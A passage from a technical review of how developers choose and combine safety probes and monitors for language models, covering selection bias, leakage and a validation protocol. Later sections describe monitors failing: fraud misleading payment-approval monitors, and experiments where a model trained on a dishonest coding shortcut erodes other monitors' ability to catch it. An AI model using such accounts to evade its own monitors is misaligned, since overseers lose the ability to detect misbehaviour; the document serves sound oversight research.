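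Turning this difference into a better combined detector was harder. Sim and Park also combined logistic-regression scores with a measure of how close each prompt was to the average safe and unsafe prompts. Across all seven unfamiliar benchmarks, the combination had an AUROC of 0.890, slightly better than its two parts (0.882 and 0.874). But on the three hardest benchmarks, it scored 0.829, while the distance measure alone scored 0.837. Logistic regression probably gets too much weight on unfamiliar data because the developer has to fit the weights on familiar data, where logistic regression is much more accurate than the distance measure (0.950 against 0.883).

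The deception probes had different names but similar scores, and these results show that detectors that look similar can also behave differently. Appearance is therefore an unreliable guide to whether detectors miss different cases. Using a general diversity score instead would not fix this, because Kuncheva and Whitaker found such scores poor at predicting the accuracy of real teams of classifiers.

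### What a probe adds to the model's own refusals

A model that refuses harmful requests already works as a detector, so a new probe should catch requests that the model would answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes with the models' own refusals on 15 open models. They used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that many of the harmful ones looked innocent and the harmless ones looked dangerous. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

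Mishra and colleagues made the comparison fair by setting each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. They tested 38 versions, which they call readers. Half read the last token of the user's request, and the other half read the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the request and the model's answer.

The model refused about 32% of harmful prompts. At the end of the request, a published method called Latent Guard caught 23% of them, and a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught about 32%. A text classifier trained on the same examples caught 33%.

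At the end of the template, Latent Guard caught 44%, and its median gain over the same model's refusals was 7.4 percentage points. But the model is about to answer at this position, so Latent Guard could be detecting the decision to refuse instead of the harm in the request. Mishra and colleagues tested this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A detector that responds only to the request should give similar scores on both models, while one that detects the decision should give a higher score on the model that refused.

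Readers that mostly assessed the request caught at most 3 percentage points more than the model's refusals did, in the median model. Every reader with a larger gain also tracked its own model's decision to answer or refuse. Such a reader is likely to fail when the developer most needs it, because an argument that persuades the model to answer also lowers the reader's score.

Some of the gain also came from how the researchers identified refusals. They searched for standard phrases, so they counted polite refusals that were worded differently as answers. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or reworded refusals. A reader that flagged those prompts got credit for catching cases the model had already at least partly handled.

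The model's refusals and a probe that judges the request could each catch 32% of the harmful prompts without catching the same ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the probe adds nothing to the refusals, despite the paper's title.

The results for each kind of rewording suggest that refusals and readers catch different prompts. When a harmful request came with an argument that made it sound legitimate, models refused only 4.7% of the prompts, while the best reader at the end of the request caught 26%. That reader must therefore have caught at least roughly 21% that the models did not refuse. For simple changes of wording, such as slang or misspellings, models refused 65%, while most of the readers at this position caught 30% to 62%.

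Using both detectors would therefore catch more than using either alone, but it would also flag between 4.5% and 9% of the harmless prompts. Mishra and colleagues didn't compare the pair with a single detector at that higher false-alarm rate. Their thresholds also depended on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, and some of the extra 21% may be requests the model answered harmlessly.

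Llama Guard 3, an external classifier trained to recognise unsafe prompts, was the stronger independent check. It caught 40% at the matched false-alarm rate, and it flagged about 19% of the harmful prompts that the models appeared to answer, roughly as many as the template readers did. Its score can't be a copy of the monitored model's decision because it doesn't use that model's activations.

### Detectors that read the same evidence

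Where a detector gets its information may matter more than how it works. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied language models that check payments before an AI agent makes them. Fraud attempts tended to mislead the monitors that read the same manipulated source, even monitors from different model families. Monitors that checked another record could still catch the fraud.

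Zanolini tested only payment approval, mostly with twelve small open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to detectors of unsafe behaviour. The general point probably does, because probes and external classifiers all depend on the same conversation, and none of them can detect behaviour that leaves no sign in it. To detect an agent lying about its work, the developer can add a detector that reads the execution record. But when a user hides the purpose of a harmful request, there may be no other record to check.

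## Whether the available data can support the choice

Every method for choosing detectors ultimately compares their scores on labelled cases. With a hundred candidates and only a few dozen unsafe cases, much of the top scorer's lead may be due to luck.

### The best of many useless probes

A useless probe scores safe and unsafe cases alike, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Its measured AUROC varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

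√((*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*)),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of unsafe and safe cases. With 25 of each, this is 0.082. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 independent useless probes has an expected AUROC of 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.082, or about 0.71.

| Unsafe and safe cases | Standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
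|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 0.082 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 37 and 295 (as in AgentDecept) | 0.050 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 250 and 250 | 0.026 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Choosing a set makes this worse. If a developer averaged the scores of the five best of the 100 useless probes, the combination would reach an AUROC of about 0.8 on the same 50 cases.

Real pools contain some good probes, but the top-scoring probe's measured AUROC is still too high. Suppose the true AUROCs in a pool of 100 average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 25 safe and 25 unsafe cases, chance adds an error to each measured AUROC, with a standard deviation of about 0.074. The top-scoring probe will then score about 0.9, while its true AUROC will be about 0.77 on average. That is better than the pool's average of 0.70, but the developer would overestimate the probe's AUROC by about 0.13. *Bootstrapping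 the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) cites tests on real datasets in which this bias in AUROC was often between 5% and 10% for samples of fewer than 100.

Correlation between candidates reduces the inflation. Suppose the measured AUROCs of any two useless probes have a correlation of *r*, which will be close to the within-class correlation of their scores. Each measurement then has a part that all the probes share and a part of its own, and only the second can put one probe ahead of another. The expected best of 100 becomes

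0.5 + √(1 − *r*) × 2.5 × 0.082,

which is 0.65 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.57 when *r* is 0.9. What matters is therefore how many really different candidates the pool contains, and fifty copies of one probe add nothing to the inflation. But the shared part of the error remains. When *r* is 0.9, about one sample in six raises the whole pool by 0.08 or more, and the developer can't discover this by comparing the probes with one another.

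Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the inflation on data with realistic correlations. They took gene-activity data from studies of colon and prostate cancer and shuffled the labels, which kept the correlations between genes but broke any link with the disease. They then cross-validated 124 variants of ten standard classification methods. The median lowest error rate was 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data, whereas random guessing would give 50%. Unequal class sizes may explain some of the gap, because always guessing the larger class is wrong less than half the time.

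Such luck can be mistaken for real improvement. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* found that, in small samples, bias normally accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement from optimising classifiers for Alzheimer's disease.

### Strict false-alarm rates need many safe cases

Recall at a strict false-alarm rate depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 safe cases yield only about ten alarms, and ten alarms are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. If a detector raises no alarms, the developer needs about 3,000 safe cases to conclude with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

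Developers can collect safe cases from ordinary traffic, but a few harmful requests will be mixed in. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a good detector flags ten requests out of 10,000, one of those flags may be correct but counted as a false alarm. Unsafe cases are harder to collect. A detector that catches 20 of 25 has a measured recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 93%.

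These calculations assume independent cases. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 cases for a claim about new people. Similarly, 10,000 harmless prompts built from 50 templates provide little evidence of how often a detector would flag other kinds of prompts.

### Leakage and out-of-fold scores

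Selection bias arises even when every score comes from cases not used to train the probe. Leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training or selection, adds to this bias. A developer who chooses a set makes three fits, and each can leak into the next.

A probe with more parameters than training examples can usually fit those examples perfectly. If the developer then uses the probes' scores on the same examples to fit the weights that combine them, the most overfitted probes look the most reliable and, as *pystacked* (2022) warns, get too much weight.

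The remedy is to use out-of-fold scores. The developer cross-validates the probes themselves and records the scores for each held-out part, or fold, in a table with one row per case and one column per probe. Each score therefore comes from a probe that did not train on that case. The developer fits the combining weights to this table and then retrains the probes on all the cases. *Super Learner* (2026) sets out this procedure, which *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (2022) traces to work by David Wolpert in 1992 and Leo Breiman in 1996.

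Choosing the set is the third fit to the data. If the developer chooses five probes using all the cases and then cross-validates only the combining weights, the test cases have already influenced the choice. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 60 randomly labelled cases and 10,000 meaningless features. Ranking the features on all 60 cases before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while ranking them again using only the training cases in each split gives 51.7%. They constructed these figures for teaching, so the size of the gap is not an experimental result.

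Leakage can also come from related cases. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 very long attack prompts, made by adding code to shorter harmful requests. They removed 1,711 that matched requests in the short-prompt training data, leaving 436. A random split would have tested the probes largely on requests already used to train them.

### A protocol for choosing a set

The following protocol combines these precautions with the selection methods described earlier.

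1. Set aside one whole behaviour and one whole dataset, with their safe and unsafe cases, before training anything.
2. Group the remaining cases by source, keeping together those that share a prompt template, conversation or user. Divide the groups into folds so that each behaviour appears in several folds.
3. Train every probe on all the folds but one, score the remaining fold, and repeat to build the table of out-of-fold scores.
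4. Remove probes that failed the confounder tests and select a set from the rest, for example by greedy selection.
5. Fit the combining weights to the chosen set's out-of-fold scores.
6. Draw a random sample of the groups with replacement, repeat steps 4 and 5 on it, and measure the resulting set on the groups that the sample left out. Do this a few hundred times.
7. Retrain the chosen probes on all the development cases, and set the threshold on safe cases that no earlier step used.
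8. Test the finished system once on the behaviour and dataset from step 1.

| Precaution | Error it guards against | Cost in data |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aside a behaviour and a dataset | Detectors that work only on familiar threats and sources | All of their unsafe cases |
| Splitting by source | Counting near-copies as new cases | The number of sources limits the evidence |
| Out-of-fold scores | Too much weight on overfitted probes | With five folds, each probe trains on about four fifths of the cases |
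| Selection on resamples | Mistaking a lucky winner for a good one | No extra cases, but each resample leaves out about 37% of the groups |
| Fresh safe cases for the threshold | More false alarms than planned | Thousands of safe cases |
| A single final test | Gradually tuning the system to the test | The developer needs new data after any change |

Step 6 gives an estimate of performance that accounts for the selection of probes. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions* uses the same idea, which lets the developer reuse the table from step 3 without training more probes. Step 6 also records how often each probe enters the set, which is a fuller version of the split-half check on the deception probes. If two near-copies alternate across resamples, the developer can keep either. If a probe appears in only a third of the resamples and nothing similar replaces it in the rest, its place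 in the set probably depends on a few cases.

Nested cross-validation is a stricter alternative. The developer leaves out one source, runs steps 3 to 5 on the others, tests the result on the omitted source, and repeats this for every source. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) also puts the resampling inside each round, so that the omitted cases never affect which features are selected. With eight sources and 100 probes, each round requires 700 training runs for the out-of-fold scores and five more for the chosen set, for a total of 5,640. This is manageable for linear probes but takes a lot of compute for external classifiers.

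*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that nesting is usually unnecessary, which is reasonable if the goal is only to choose a probe or classifier. In the invented pool, the ordinary method found a probe with a true AUROC of 0.77, even though it overstated the score. But a developer who deploys a safety system also needs an accurate estimate of how many unsafe cases it will miss.

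The developer also needs an unbiased error estimate when comparing selection rules. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a method with one adjustable setting reaches an error of 0.10 and another with five settings reaches 0.06. The second method's error may be lower only because it had more chances to fit noise. Similarly, a rule that tries 490 sets of detectors has an advantage over one that ranks the candidates once, unless the developer compares the rules on new cases.

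The protocol requires a fair amount of data. Suppose a developer has 400 unsafe cases and sets aside 100 of them for the final test. If the system's true recall is 80%, its measured recall on those 100 will usually be between 72% and 88%, so the test can't distinguish two sets whose recall differs by five points. A developer with only 25 unsafe cases can't usefully follow the protocol, and would do better to pick about five probes in advance, based on their training data and confounder tests, and average them with equal weights. If the developer then compared the five probes, the best would have an expected AUROC of only 0.60 even if all of them were useless.

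### How the Gemini probes were compared

Kramár and colleagues followed several of these steps, although they were choosing a single probe. Their training, validation and test sets shared no prompts and were deliberately different in content. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts in the test set were all about coding, while none of those in the validation set were. For each design, they trained probes from different random starting points, picked the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, and reported its test error.

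Picking the starting point with the best validation score out of 100, instead of the median one, lowered the test error by an average of 0.008, though it raised the error slightly for one design. The choice of design mattered more. With median starting points, the error was 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 0.025 for the best design. For most designs, another starting point would have done noticeably better on the test set than the one picked by validation score. A better validation set might not recover the whole difference, because the best test score out of 100 is partly luck.

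They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. The resulting probes improved less on the test data than on the validation data. The researchers think much of the early improvement came from random differences between starting points, which is the same selection bias on a larger scale.

The most important comparison was between short and long inputs. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000.

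| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

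An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling version calculates a weighted average for every window of ten tokens and uses the highest. A MultiMax probe has several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. The five detectors are hard to tell apart on short prompts, but on long ones the plain attention probe misses most attacks and the MultiMax probe flags most harmless prompts. A developer who tested the detectors only on short prompts could easily have chosen either of those two.

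The researchers used no long inputs to train or validate the probes, except for one attention probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. The long-input results are therefore a fair test of the starting points and thresholds. They are a less strict test of the design, because the researchers chose the rolling probe after seeing test results. They rejected a variant with a lower test error because its error bars were much wider.

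When the training runs were resampled and the best-of-100 selection was repeated each time, the rolling probe beat the plain attention probe in over 99.6% of resamples but beat AlphaEvolve's design in only 51%. This method accounts for luck in training but not for the limited number of test prompts. There were 812 long harmless prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 1.2% means only ten false alarms. The results strongly support rejecting the designs that failed on long inputs, but they don't establish which of the remaining designs is best.

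### When a detector has helped to train the model

The discussion so far assumes that the monitored model stays fixed, but a developer might also use a detector's score in training, to reward the model for answers that look safe. A low score afterwards is weaker evidence of safety, because training can lower the score either by improving the model's behaviour or by teaching it to misbehave in ways the detector misses.

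If training removes every kind of answer that a detector flags, the only unsafe answers left are the ones it misses, so its recall falls to zero. A reserved detector, which was not used in training, then has to catch those misses. In the earlier example, two detectors each missed 10% of unsafe cases and their misses had a correlation of 0.5, so the second caught only 45% of what the first missed. A reserved detector can therefore lose much of its value even if no one trained against it. Using a detector to choose among several versions of a model has a similar effect.

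Experiments reported in July 2026 measured such spillover directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems it could pass with a dishonest shortcut, and reduced its reward when a monitor flagged its work as suspicious. The monitors included a weaker and a stronger language model, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.99 before training, and two linear probes. In each run, one monitor affected the reward while the others only scored the model's work. The probes read the model's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so any decline in their performance came from changes in what the model wrote.

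Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors clearly worse at separating dishonest solutions from honest ones, and training against the weaker language model made the probes worse. But training against the stronger language model improved most of the other monitors. In one run against the weaker language model, the separation achieved by a version of the stronger one fell from 3.75 standard deviations to 1.25, which lowers the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. Its suspicion scores for honest code had risen. Across the experiments, drops in suspicion scores seemed to spill over to other monitors more than losses of separation did, so resetting the threshold may restore some of a reserved monitor's value. The experiments covered one model and one kind of task, and many of the estimates have wide error bars. They show that spillover can happen, but they aren't enough to predict which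 pairs of detectors it will affect.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers trained two models to be less harmful and a third to be more honest, using only probe scores and a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the probes were fixed, the models soon satisfied them but still gave harmful answers. Harmfulness fell when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. Honesty on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

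The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models. For harmfulness, these had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for probes on the original models. For dishonesty, the figures were 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. They reported the best layer in each case, which inflates every figure a little, but they did the same for the original models. On MASK, the new probes scored much lower, at 0.69 and 0.72, but the probe on the original model reached only 0.73.

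| | July experiments | September study |
|---|---|---|
| Detector checked after training | One left unchanged | A new probe |
| Text it scored | The trained model's own solutions | Mostly answers from existing datasets or the original model |
| Result | Sometimes much worse at separating the classes | Nearly as good as before |

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. The September study shows that the trained models still represented harm and dishonesty in a form a new probe could detect, at least in the text the researchers gave the models. It doesn't show that an old probe would still work, or that a new one would catch whatever misbehaviour remains after training. The July experiments tested unchanged monitors on the trained model's own work, which is closer to how a developer would use a reserved detector, but they didn't test whether retraining the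 probes would have made them work again.

A developer who trains a model against detectors should therefore keep at least one out of training, preferably one that shares few misses with the detectors in use. After training, the developer should collect new labelled answers from the model, reset the thresholds and retrain the probes. Checking the reserved detector during training can reveal a decline early, but the detector becomes less independent each time the developer changes the training because of its score.
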